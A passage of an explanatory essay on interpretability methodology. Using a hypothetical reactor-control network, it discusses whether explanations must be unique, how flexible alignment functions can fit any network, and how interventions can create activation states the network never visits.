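A similar problem arises with the reactor. A network might compare the banks' worth per step, or it might calculate how many steps each bank would need and pick the smaller number. Either method would produce the results in the table. A finer test can distinguish them, because a network that counts steps would switch banks when bank 1's reading passed about 1.82, instead of 1.94. For a cut of 20%, it would switch at about 1.72. There may still be other methods that nobody has thought of.

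Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Others might demand stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence at once. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) takes the stricter approach. It treats a network's layers as successive moments in a changing system, and looks for a method that provably gives only one description of each network.

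The pragmatic reply is largely sufficient for actuator preference. A controller needs information about how worth depends on position and strength to compare either worths or distances, so either comparison would count as using the physics, while a fixed habit would not. A shortcut that multiplies rod strength by closeness to the middle of the core is harder to judge, because interventions, like behavioural tests, may be unable to distinguish it from worth without a taller core.

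### Mappings that fit any network

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need an alignment between the two. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as assigning part of the network to each variable in the algorithm, with a function that translates that part's activations into the variable's values. A single direction, read linearly, is a very simple alignment. Researchers can also find an alignment by training a flexible function.

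*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limit on this function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network under mild conditions. One of the conditions is that different inputs always lead to different activations. A powerful enough function can then work out the input from the activations and do the algorithm's calculation itself. In experiments, flexible functions achieved nearly perfect scores even on networks with random weights. The functions also worked on new test data, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem.

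The paper recommends linear functions where there is reason to think the network represents the quantity linearly. Otherwise, it suggests weighing an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. The reactor test follows the first recommendation and fixes the direction before anyone sees how the network responds. Because the test is linear, it would miss worth encoded in a more complicated form. Repeating the test on an untrained network would not help much, since that network can't write valid commands.

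### States the network never visits

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. In the reactor test, the prompt describes bank 1's rods as ordinary, while the altered activations encode them as twice as strong. This mismatch never occurred in training, so the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how the network normally works. A large change to the activations could even affect the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

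Copying readings from real runs reduces the risk of disruption, because each reading is at least one that the network produces by itself. A graded response also makes disruption an unlikely explanation. If the first number changes from 112 to 114 as the reading rises from 2.10 to 3.00, disruption would have to produce the right number each time. Researchers can also compare the altered run with a real run in which the prompt states that bank 1's rods are twice as strong. If the network doesn't write 114 there too, the prediction was wrong for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

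*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about networks should disclose the assumptions behind those claims. For the reactor, two such assumptions would be that the altered reading leaves the rest of the calculation intact and that results from a few starting positions hold elsewhere. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring a general role from a few tested inputs, and adds that a route sufficient to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it. A network might use worth when both banks are near the middle of the core but rely on a habit when one is fully withdrawn, so researchers would have to repeat the test across the whole range of positions.
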